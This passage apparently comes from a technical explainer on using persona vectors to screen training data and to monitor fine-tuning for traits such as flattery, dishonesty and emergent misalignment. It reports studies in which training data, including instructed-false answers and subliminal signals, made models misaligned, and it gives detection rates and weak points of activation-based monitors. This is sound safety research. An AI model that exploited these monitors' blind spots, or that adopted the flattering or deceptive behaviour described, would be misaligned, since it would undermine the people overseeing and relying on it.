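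A more realistic test used Qwen2-7B, a base model, fine-tuned on human-written conversations from the OpenAssistant project. Fine-tuning on all the data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that plain projection ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but the evil score reached only 0.8. The safety gain is modest, since all these evil scores are at the very bottom of a 100-point scale.

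### Comparison with text classifiers and gradient methods

An alternative is to have another model read the text. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 samples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used several methods to choose 6,000 samples to remove, then retrained on the rest.

| How they chose the samples to remove | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
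|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Judge model reading the text | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The probe in this test is closely related to plain projection. Rosser and Lee trained it to separate answers that show the behaviour from answers that don't, then applied it to each document's mean activation. The probe did well, but the judge did better, as expected when the harm is obvious from the text.

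In the table, influence functions also removed slightly more of the risky advice than activation similarity did, yet left twice as much misalignment, so the risky samples can't all have mattered equally. Paulo and colleagues tested this with 5,900 samples of bad career advice, which made 45% of the answers from OLMo 3 7B misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the samples barely changed the rate. Removing the 20% with the most influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%. Each result is based on 12 training runs with different random seeds. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, rated every sample harmful, and removing the ones it rated worst made no significant difference. A judge model's ratings of wrongness, overconfidence and similar qualities also predicted the effect less well than influence did. A text classifier that is excellent at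 separating bad advice from good can therefore still fail to identify which bad advice matters most.

For large datasets, the choice of screening method depends largely on cost. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* extends persona-vector screening to preference data, in which each prompt comes with an accepted and a rejected response. After training on 378,000 such pairs, OLMo 2 7B had started to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire averaged the activation differences between complying and refusing responses to get a direction, then ranked the pairs by how closely the activation difference between their accepted and rejected responses matched it. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than ranking with a judge model or a gradient-based method did. Scoring the whole dataset cost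 about $30, compared with $500 for the judge and $320 for the gradient method. However, both alternatives did better than Goodfire's method at the smallest number of removals tested, so which method does best depends on how many pairs are removed.

Influence functions are not a reliable standard for judging scores that take less compute. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used them to find training samples that should make four models more or less willing to say that a question has no reliable answer. Deleting those samples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those samples worked much better than rewriting the responses in random samples.

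Some traits may not depend on particular samples. Rosser and Lee studied ordinary assistant habits in OLMo 3 7B, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of documents generally reduced these habits no more than removing random documents. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet the habit persisted. Most of the habits also appeared after training on coding problems alone. Refusal was the one clear exception. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant persona and that almost any chat data brings it out. Flattery could well be part of that persona, in which case removing the most flattering stories would not prevent it.

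### False facts and two ways of teaching them

Training data can misalign a model even when it contains nothing harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on false but innocuous answers and tested whether persona vectors gave any warning of misalignment.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues collected wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. For example, a trivia answer at the lowest level places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one at the highest says it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. When the training answers were about mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest, with little loss of general ability. The fine-tuned models gave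 wrong answers when they wrote freely, but still assigned more probability to the correct answers in multiple-choice questions. The researchers attribute the misalignment to this inconsistency.

The experimenters asked each fine-tuned model 50 neutral questions and compared its projections on eight persona vectors with those of the original model. Projections on the dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism vectors rose the most in all four domains, and they rose further as the training answers became more wrong.

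The same three traits were detectable in the datasets before Qwen2.5-7B was trained on them. Within each domain, the datasets' plain projections on these traits rose with the wrongness of the answers. For dishonesty, the median rank correlation with the wrongness level was 0.80. But the domains had different baselines, and even the most wrong sports answers scored below average on dishonesty. Across all twenty datasets, the correlation between a dataset's trait score and the misalignment that training on it produced was 0.78 for machiavellianism and 0.55 for overconfidence, but only 0.05 for dishonesty. A projection can therefore rank similar datasets, but no single cut-off works for all of them.

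The other half of the study concerned single facts, such as the result of the Brexit referendum. For each of twelve facts that the model already represented as true, the experimenters produced one true dataset and two false ones. To make the "instructed-false" dataset, they told a model to answer questions about the topic incorrectly, based on a particular false claim, and never to admit it. For the "immersive-false" dataset, they described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. They deleted all these instructions before fine-tuning, so the student saw only questions and answers.

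Both versions taught the model to assert the false fact, but the instructed version made it more misaligned for all twelve facts on one set of test questions and for eleven on the other. Results from a truthfulness probe suggest this is because the immersive version tended to replace the old fact, whereas the instructed version more often changed the model's answers and left the old fact in place. The more clearly a model still represented the true fact as true after training, the more misaligned it was, with a correlation of 0.96 for the instructed version on the first set of questions.

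Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then tested, on seven of the facts, whether any screening method would have picked out the worse dataset. The safety classifier Llama Guard and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most about 2% and 1% of any false-fact dataset, respectively, although both flagged more than 75% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A simple classifier based on word counts separated the two versions with 89% accuracy, but it had mostly learned wording specific to each fact, so its accuracy fell to 60% on a fact it had not been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

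Persona vectors did better than the content filters, but not well enough. Both false datasets scored higher than their true counterparts on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the vectors did detect falsehood. But the two false datasets had about the same average scores, including on evil, so the averages did not indicate that one would do more harm.

A fact-by-fact comparison in the paper's appendix complicates this result. The instructed version scored significantly higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The versions also differed on dishonesty for four facts and on manipulativeness for three, while the instructed version tended to score lower on evil and callousness. The claim that persona vectors can't be used to distinguish the versions is therefore too strong. But the instructions behind the worse dataset called for a compliant,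 unqualified answer, so the sycophancy score may reflect those instructions rather than the harm. Testing this would require datasets written in some other way. Without knowing the outcome, few people would have treated a small rise in sycophancy as a warning of broad misalignment.

### Screening without a list of traits

A persona vector covers only the trait someone chose to extract, so a dataset can pass all eight tests and still cause a problem nobody thought of. Other methods at least partly avoid relying on a fixed list of traits.

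In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) predict how fine-tuning on a dataset will change a model's behaviour. They average the untrained model's activations at the last token of each training sample, add a multiple of that average while the model answers test questions, and measure how its behaviour changes. For a subliminal learning dataset that raised Qwen3-14B's preference for pandas from 13% to 30%, the method predicted 26%. Keyword searches and a GPT-4o reader detected nothing. The method took about a fifth of the GPU time of fine-tuning.

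The size of an effect was harder to predict. One dataset raised the model's preference for Ronald Reagan from 9% to 98%, but the prediction was 22%. For New York City, the method predicted a rise, but the preference fell sharply. Wang and colleagues also report the best result over a range of steering strengths, but a developer couldn't identify the best strength without knowing the outcome. The developer still has to choose test questions, and the method was tested on whole datasets, not individual samples.

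In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a large set of features, many of them interpretable and only a few active at once. They run statistical tests to find which features differ most between preferred and rejected responses, and a person reads the resulting list of concepts. With this method they found that a widely used open preference dataset made a model easier to manipulate into harmful answers. Stories have no rejected versions, but stories from a matched control teacher could plausibly be used for the comparison instead. The method can only identify concepts for which the autoencoder has a feature.

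Goodfire's clustering method groups test prompts with the training pairs that resemble the changes in the model's answers. One group revealed a rise in compliance with harmful requests, which no one had named in advance. The method needs a trained model to compare with the untrained one, so it can diagnose a trait after training but can't screen the data beforehand. Recovering a direction from the dataset by optimisation also needs no named trait.

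### Stories about villains

Stories are a hard case for any of these scores, because a story can contain a trait without recommending it. Suppose a cautionary tale has 1,000 tokens. The villain speaks for 200 of them, with an average projection of 6 on the evil vector, and the other 800 average 1. The whole story scores (200 × 6 + 800 × 1) / 1,000 = 2.0. Another story has no villain, but its narrator treats small cruelties as normal, and it scores 1.5 throughout. Plain projection ranks the cautionary tale as more dangerous, though a reader worried about what a student model might learn could easily consider the second story worse.

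None of the studies above compared stories that condemn a villain with stories that admire him, so the claim that condemnation goes unnoticed is an inference. The closest evidence is in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). The paper identified autoencoder features that caused misaligned answers when used for steering, then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated those features most. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation, including fan-site pages about fictional characters.

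Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably misalign the models. Even after Vetter and colleagues cleaned the texts and gave each a matching prompt, fewer than 5% of answers were misaligned, and up to 32% were incoherent. Yet training on the raw texts made the targeted feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. A high score before training, and even a shift in the predicted direction afterwards, can therefore occur without coherent misbehaviour.

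This should not reassure the developer much. Vetter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and responses inspired by the same web texts. Training on these pairs led Gemma 3 27B to give up to 10.4% misaligned answers with little incoherence, compared with at most 4% for pairs inspired by random documents. The teacher's stories resemble these pairs in that a model wrote them in response to prompts. *Story Imprinting* also showed that a character's conduct in short synthetic stories can carry over to an assistant. The developer can't determine from the projection alone whether a villain's lines are harmless or will lead the student to pick up the villain's traits.

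Projection difference should help, because the reference model will usually write a villain too when the prompt asks for one. Goodfire's results illustrate the benefit of comparing responses to the same prompt. Three of its five highest-ranked pairs involved requests for comic fiction with explicit content, but requests for fiction also appeared among the five lowest. The ranking depended on whether the accepted response complied or refused, not on the genre. A developer can also score dialogue, narration and ending separately, and compare each with the same part of the control teacher's stories. Nobody has yet validated these passage-level scores, so they are best used to decide what to read.

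### Setting a threshold and checking it

Baselines differ between domains, models and layers, so a cut-off such as "projection difference above 2" means nothing by itself. It is better to set the cut-off using the control teacher's stories. If 1% of the control stories exceed it, ordinary variation would put about 100 of the teacher's ten thousand stories above it. If 600 are above it, roughly 500 need another explanation.

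It is also worth comparing the averages, because if the trait is spread thinly over all the stories, as in subliminal learning, no single story may stand out. Suppose the teacher's stories have a mean projection difference of 0.30 and the control's 0.05, with a standard deviation of 2 in both sets. With ten thousand stories in each, the standard error of the gap is about 0.03, so a gap of 0.25 is far too large to be chance. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, removing the teacher's top 300 stories would lower its average by about 0.14. But removing the control's top 300 would lower its average by as much, and the teacher's remaining stories would still carry the trait. The developer would do better to replace the dataset, or at least to test it as a whole.

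People should then read a sample of stories without knowing their scores. The sample should include stories from well above the cut-off, close to it and far below it, because reading only the top-ranked stories reveals those wrongly flagged but not those missed. Readers can note whether each story shows the trait, whether it approves of the trait, and what else might explain the score. If most of the top stories are ordinary villain tales, the vector is picking up villainy and the developer needs a better one. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many stories were missed. If 2 of 50 stories from below the cut-off are flattering, the best estimate is that about 380 of the 9,400 stories below it are, but the 95% interval runs from about 50 to 1,300. Readers will also miss any trait that leaves no visible trace in the text.

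The final test is to retrain one student on all the stories, a second without the flagged stories, and a third without an equal number of stories chosen at random. The random control is essential because in Rosser and Lee's finance test, random removal alone lowered misalignment by almost five points, and a developer without that control would have credited the improvement to the filter. Several random seeds are also necessary because the effects that Paulo and colleagues measured were only 5 to 10 points. Trying a few cut-offs, such as the top 5%, 10% and 20%, shows whether the benefit grows with the amount removed.

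The developer should judge the students by their behaviour on new questions, because the projection that selected the stories can't also confirm the choice. The developer should also test the students' general ability. In one of Rosser and Lee's runs, a filter appeared to work mainly because the retrained model had failed to become a proper assistant. If removing the flagged stories does no better than removing random ones, the trait may come from the dataset as a whole or from the reference model. Before giving up on the ranking, the developer could also try keeping the prompts of the flagged stories and rewriting the stories without the trait, as Luo and colleagues' results suggest.

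## Reusing a persona vector in a later or related checkpoint

Suppose the developer extracted a flattery vector from the reference model, checked it, and then trained the student on the teacher's stories. To look for flattery in the student, the developer can reuse the old vector or extract a new one. With the old vector, the developer can measure how far the student's activations have moved along the direction that corresponded to flattery before training. Comparing the old vector with a new one shows whether the direction for flattery has changed.

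### Keeping to one ruler

Mixing the two vectors gives a meaningless number, even when they are nearly identical. In the two-dimensional example, the old vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the new one is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.96. On the same neutral questions, the reference model's mean activation is (2, 6) and the student's is (4, 5).

| | Projection of reference model | Projection of student | Change |
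|---|---|---|---|
| Old vector | 6.0 | 6.4 | +0.4 |
| New vector | 5.2 | 6.2 | +1.0 |

Each row measures both models with the same vector. Scoring each model with its own vector would give 6.2 − 6.0 = 0.2, which does not measure movement along either direction. The two rows also differ by more than a factor of two, so both are worth reporting.

The old vector is the better default because the developer chose it before seeing the result. However, it could miss flattery that the student has come to represent in another direction. A new vector could detect this, but it is extracted from answers the model writes, and a student that has learned to flatter may write different ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the answers behind their vectors and found that sadism became more common in the evil answers early in pretraining, while indirectness became rarer in the sycophantic ones. To separate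 a change in the answers from a change in the representation, the developer can have both models read the same saved answers and compute a vector from each model's activations.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, from four models before fine-tuning, and used only these vectors to monitor training. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its mean activation had moved along each vector. A regression fitted on other training runs then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven changes. On 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, this monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. A single vector for evil, also extracted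 before fine-tuning, missed 3.7% and wrongly flagged 25.5%.

A model can move along old persona vectors without becoming harmful. Nghiem and colleagues also trained models on either dangerous sports advice or harmless answers to the same prompts. In the Llama and Qwen models, harmless training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as dangerous training did, yet it produced almost no misaligned answers. The monitor still distinguished the two cases because it used the pattern across all seven traits. It failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibration did not make it reliable. A developer whose reference model already flatters people should therefore not reuse a threshold set on a model that doesn't.

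### Persona vectors during pretraining

Fine-tuning on ten thousand stories changes a model much less than pretraining, the initial training on trillions of tokens of text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether persona vectors last through pretraining. They tried to extract vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour from each of 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, taken between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens into training. They then steered each checkpoint with its own vectors.

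The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. The representations may have formed earlier, because extraction needs coherent answers that show the trait, and the earliest checkpoints couldn't produce them. The traits developed at different rates. Steering towards evil reached its full effect at around 12 billion tokens, whereas steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

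A checkpoint's ability to act out a trait poorly predicted how well its vector worked. Some checkpoints produced few usable answers, but their vectors steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints. A student that rarely gives clearly flattering answers may therefore still yield a good flattery vector if enough answers pass the filter.

The persona vectors changed direction considerably over pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vectors from the final checkpoint. Most of the change came early, and vectors from neighbouring checkpoints stayed similar throughout.

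### Old vectors in post-trained models

OLMo's post-training, which turned the base model into an assistant, had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used persona vectors extracted during pretraining to steer the model after each stage. Even vectors from very early in pretraining steered the final assistant towards their traits, though later ones generally had larger effects.

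A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that a vector has stopped working. The vector may still work because part of it points along the final vector. An early vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3 to the final vector has a component of 0.3 along the final vector and about 0.95 perpendicular to it. If steering adds the early vector scaled to half the length of a typical activation, the component along the final vector is 15% of the activation's length, which may be enough. The perpendicular part may also promote the trait, since many different vectors can have the same steering effect. Steering with the perpendicular part alone would help to distinguish these explanations.

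Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran their random and shuffled controls on base checkpoints, each steered with its own vectors, but not on the post-trained models used to test transfer. The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary push of the same size would work in a base model, but they do not directly rule this out for a post-trained model.

Post-training weakened the effects of some vectors. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only the effect of the impolite vectors, and DPO accounted for most of the drop for the evil and sycophancy vectors. A vector can therefore have less effect in a student because training made the student harder to steer, even if the student still represents the trait in the same way.

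Results on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, broadly matched those on OLMo. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 15 checkpoints, the first at 1.4% of pretraining, so they could not test whether vectors form as early as in OLMo. Vectors changed direction less than in OLMo, and most still steered the assistant version. The important exception was evil, whose vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the assistant version. A vector whose direction is stable during pretraining may therefore still fail after post-training. Steering strength may explain part of the difference between traits, because it was 0.3 times a typical activation for evil, compared with 0.5 for sycophancy and 0.7 for impoliteness.

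When a model's refusals prevented Zeng and colleagues from extracting a persona vector directly, they took a working one from a related fine-tuned variant, although some refusals persisted in the model's written reasoning. They leave open whether their wider map of traits still holds after fine-tuning.

### A transplant between relatives

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved a direction between models that shared only their pretraining. They fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and extracted a misalignment direction from each version's misaligned and aligned answers. They then added the direction to a model from another branch, which had never been trained on insecure code.

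In one of the larger tests, 3.55% of the base model's answers were misaligned when it was steered with a direction from the instruction-tuned branch, compared with 0.55% without steering, 0.90% with a random direction and 0.38% with a sentiment direction of the same length. Across three separate fine-tuning runs, the average was 2.83%, against about 1.1% for random directions, or roughly 23 misaligned answers in 800 instead of 9. The misaligned answers were spread over all eight test questions, so one odd question can't explain the result.

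The effect is real but small. The 2.83% average leaves out a fourth run, which gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to compute a direction. The average therefore covers only transplants from models that had become misaligned enough for a direction to be computed.

The effect of a transplanted vector also depends on the recipient model. Drake and Eberstadt say a transplant was necessary because the base model contains the direction but can't express it coherently. But in a later test with recalibrated steering strengths, the base model did give misaligned answers, while two instruction-tuned models resisted. These results are hard to reconcile. A failed transplant could mean that the recipient lacks the direction or that its training stops the direction from affecting its answers.

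Experiments with model weights provide similar evidence. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogue showing a personality trait, then subtracted the original weights from the new ones. They added this difference to other models built on the same Llama model, including a Korean model and one that accepts images, and report that the personality carried over. However, the merge weakened each recipient's own changes to the Llama weights, multiplying them by 0.6, and amplified the personality changes by 1.4. The result supports the idea that models with a common ancestor can share trait changes, but it doesn't show that an activation vector will transfer at ordinary strength.

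### One shared direction or a partly shared subspace

Researchers disagree about whether different kinds of harmful training move a model along one common direction. If they do, a vector from one misaligned model should detect misalignment in related models, whatever their training data. But the vector could miss much of the change if the different kinds of training share only part of a subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations).

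The evidence for a common direction comes largely from models trained on bad advice. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that directions from models misaligned by different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Nadaf compared the activation changes in three Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct models trained on bad medical advice, bad financial advice and extreme sports. The changes scored 0.90 on an index of how much they had in common, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

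Nadaf also found shared structure before any harmful training. The original model read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics, including code. These subspaces were about 45 degrees apart, far closer than expected by chance. Removing the shared structure throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left the rate at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have removed its capacity to play a bad character rather than misalignment specifically.

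When Nadaf removed the same structure only after fine-tuning, while the model generated answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. Directions found before training can therefore be essential to how a trait forms but account for only part of its later expression. The removal may also work less well at that stage.

Li and colleagues present the strongest evidence against a single direction. They compared models trained on data in different formats and found high similarity among advice and chat datasets, but little between advice and code. Drake and Eberstadt whitened the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, and found only modest overlap even among advice datasets. Whitening removes similarity that comes only from the directions in which all activations vary most.

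| Training sets compared | Source | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice | Li and colleagues, OLMo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Li and colleagues, OLMo | -0.04 |
| Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | Li and colleagues, Qwen | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen, whitened | 0.27 |
| Financial advice and extreme sports | Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen, raw | 0.57 |
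| Financial advice and extreme sports | Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen, whitened | 0.04 |

The 0.27 similarity was the highest of Drake and Eberstadt's six whitened comparisons between training sets, and it ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 when they repeated the code training. Directions from repeated runs on the same insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise between runs can't explain most of the gap. Whitening lowered the similarity between the misalignment directions of the base and instruction-tuned versions from about 0.80 to 0.31. Comparing raw cosines from one study with whitened cosines from another therefore can't settle the dispute alone.

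Both groups also tested the effect of removing a direction taken from another model. In Drake and Eberstadt's model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the code model's direction did not reduce them. In Li and colleagues' OLMo medical model, removing its own direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. They report no random-direction control for this test, so it is unclear how much of the rise was specific to the code direction.

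Format may account for some of the disagreement. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cautions that a misalignment direction can also encode content or style. When Li and colleagues changed only the format of medical advice, the similarity fell to 0.46. Two advice datasets may therefore look similar, and a code dataset different, partly because of their content or format.

The evidence best fits a partly shared subspace, because a single universal direction would not easily explain the failed removals, and wholly separate directions would not easily explain Nadaf's results. For the developer, a vector taken from a model misaligned by bad advice is a poor substitute for one extracted from the reference model and tested on stories.

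Li and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions that resembled the training data in the original model's activations. The correlation between distance and evil score averaged -0.75. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. A student might therefore flatter mainly in situations like those in the stories, and general test questions could understate the change.

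### Choosing between the vectors

The developer doesn't have to choose before seeing how both vectors behave. A practical procedure is as follows.

1. Extract a vector from each model in exactly the same way. Also compute a vector from each model as it reads the same saved answers.
2. Report the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors, alongside the similarity between vectors from separate halves of the questions within each model. If the halves agree at 0.90 and the old and new vectors agree at 0.88, there is little sign that the representation has moved.
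3. Steer both models with both vectors. Make each push the same fraction of the recipient's typical activation length, and check that the answers remain coherent.
4. Repeat the steering with random vectors and a vector for another trait, such as humour, at the same strength.
5. Check that the old vector's projection still separates flattering answers from plain ones in the student.

Suppose the old vector raises the student's flattery score by 18 points and the new one raises it by 20, while a random vector adds 1 and the humour vector adds 3. If the old vector also passes the reading test, the developer should keep it for the main measurement, even if its cosine similarity with the new one is low. If the humour vector instead adds 15, most of the flattery vectors' effect may come from a distinctive writing style, and neither is specific enough.

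If only the new vector works in the student, the old projection still measures movement along the old direction but no longer measures flattery well. The developer should then measure both models with the new vector as well. Steering the reference model with the new vector shows whether that model already responded to the direction before training. If neither vector steers the student, it may have become resistant or may already flatter as much as the judge's scale allows. The developer then has to compare the models using behavioural tests and the reading test.

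## Measuring how far training moved the student

Once a flattery vector works in both models, the developer can measure how far training moved the student along it. Training can change both what the student writes and how it processes a given text, and each change needs its own measurement. The developer can measure the first by running both models' answers through one fixed model, and the second by running the same text through both models.

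### Fixed reader and fixed text

Write a_R(y) for the reference model's mean activation while it reads an answer y, and a_S(y) for the student's. If the two models answer the same prompt with y_R and y_S, the total difference splits exactly into two parts:

a_S(y_S) − a_R(y_R) = [a_R(y_S) − a_R(y_R)] + [a_S(y_S) − a_R(y_S)]

The first bracket is the fixed-reader shift, in which only the text changes. The second is the fixed-text shift, in which only the model changes. In the two-dimensional example, with the flattery direction (0.6, 0.8), the averages might be:

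| Reader | Text | Mean activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Reference model's answers | (2, 6) | 6.0 |
| Reference model | Student's answers | (3, 7) | 7.4 |
| Student | Student's answers | (5, 6) | 7.8 |

The fixed-reader shift is 1.4 and the fixed-text shift is 0.4. A developer who had each model read its own answers would measure a shift of 1.8 and couldn't tell how much of it came from differences in wording.

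Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) took both measurements in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. They wanted OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to vary its approach to personal advice instead of nearly always reassuring people. They trained one student on human replies from Reddit and another on the original model's replies that came closest to the human's approach. The original model wrote some of its replies with guidance from a human reply.

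With the original model processing every reply, the replies of the student trained on human text scored 2.4 standard deviations above the original model's own replies on the impolite vector and 2.1 above them on the apathetic vector. The standard deviations are those of the original model's replies. The replies of the student trained on model-written replies stayed within about 0.3 standard deviations of the original model's on all seven traits.

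The two measurements gave different results for this second student's position on the Assistant Axis. Its fixed-reader shift was only -0.06 standard deviations, meaning that its replies were almost exactly as Assistant-like as before, but its activations on those replies had a fixed-text shift of -0.63. Kumar and colleagues caution that such a difference can include a change in the coordinates themselves, so the student may not have become less Assistant-like at all. The checks from the previous section, especially whether the old vector still separates the trait in the student, help to determine whether it did.

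A fixed reader avoids the coordinate problem because all the activations come from one model. It can also read texts from models of another family. But it is effectively a text classifier, so it can't detect an internal change that doesn't affect the student's answers.

This measurement is also only as good as the vector it uses. The impolite vector separated contemptuous replies from others with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sycophancy vector scored only 0.57 at separating replies that challenged the advice seeker from replies that didn't. Accordingly, the student trained on model-written replies barely moved on sycophancy (-0.02), although its rate of constructive challenge, where the situation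 called for one, rose from about 16% to 43%. A developer looking for flattery could easily mistake a flat sycophancy score for proof that nothing had changed.

### Measuring the fixed-text shift

The developer needs a set of neutral prompts that don't mention the trait and played no part in extracting the vector. Nghiem and colleagues used 115, with technical, ethical, emotional and casual questions and a few that pressed the model to agree. Both models read every prompt in the same chat format, and the developer records the activation at the same layer and token position. The activation shift over N prompts is

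Δ = (1/N) Σ [h_S(x) − h_R(x)]

and the trait shift is its projection on the persona vector, v̂ · Δ. The developer repeats the projection for each persona vector, always with vectors from one model.

Nghiem and colleagues read activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. The alternative is to give both models the same saved answers and average activations over the answer tokens. Kumar and colleagues used the student's answers as the shared text. Repeating the measurement with the reference model's answers would show whether the shift depends on using text that the student tends to write. With either method, the persona vector should come from the same kind of position as the activations, since a vector computed from answers may not work well at the end of a prompt.

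Because both models read the same prompts, the developer can compute the change for each prompt and measure how much the changes vary. If they average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error over 115 prompts is 0.14, so the shift is probably not due to the choice of prompts. It could still be due to chance in the training run, which the developer can rule out only by training more students with other random seeds.

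### Putting shifts on a common scale

Each model's raw shift is in that model's own units. The typical length of an activation before fine-tuning varied about 80-fold across the four models that Nghiem and colleagues monitored, so the same raw shift could be large in one model and negligible in another. They therefore divided every shift by the length of the reference model's mean activation.

Kumar and colleagues instead divided the shift by a measure of spread. For the flattery vector, a suitable measure is the standard deviation of the projection among the reference model's plain answers. Including flattering answers too would increase the spread and make the shift look smaller.

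The two scales measure different things. Suppose activations have length 100, but plain answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5 along the flattery vector. A shift of 2 is 2% of the activation length but 4 standard deviations, so it is small compared with everything the activation represents and very large compared with ordinary variation in flattery. The spread is usually more informative for a claim about a trait, but it depends on the chosen answers, so a report has to specify them. The developer should calculate either scale from the reference model, because a student whose answers had become more varied would otherwise seem to have moved less.

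Even after scaling, the same size of shift can go with different behaviour in different models. In the sports experiment from the previous section, harmless training moved the Llama model by about 0.41 of its activation length across the seven traits, and none of its answers were misaligned. Dangerous training moved the Mistral model by only 0.23, yet 26.4% of its answers were misaligned. A threshold set on one model can therefore be badly wrong for another.

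### Trait-space monitoring

To deal with this, Nghiem and colleagues fitted the regression from the previous section separately for each model, with the scaled trait shifts as inputs. They fitted it on 48 training runs with four datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and ordinary maths, and tested it on 36 runs with three other datasets. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

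At the error rates given earlier, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.989, so when one dangerous checkpoint was paired with one safe one, it ranked the dangerous one higher about 99% of the time. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. The labels were somewhat noisy because each checkpoint answered only 72 questions. A single answer could change the label, since four misaligned answers are 5.6% of the total and five are 6.9%.

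The monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 dangerous runs, it first raised an alarm at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test in 16, earlier in 4 and later in 4. Its main advantage is that, once the regression is fitted, it needs no generated answers or judge model.

The comparison with other measurements depends heavily on the type of regression. A random forest combines many decision trees and can fit thresholds and interactions, whereas ridge regression is linear.

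| Input | Regression | Missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait shifts | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait shifts | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Shift along an evil persona vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Shift along an evil persona vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Length of the whole activation shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
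| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The seven traits did no better overall than the evil vector alone with a linear regression, but they did much better with a random forest. The choice of directions also mattered. Random forests fitted on seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and those fitted on seven unrelated concepts, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9%.

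A monitor may not need seven traits. When Nghiem and colleagues dropped traits one at a time, a random forest with only the honesty vector still missed only 2.8%. The evil vector also came from a different procedure, which averaged activations over answers and measured them on 20 prompts instead of 115. Part of its disadvantage may come from that procedure rather than from using a single direction.

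### Why harmless and harmful runs can look alike

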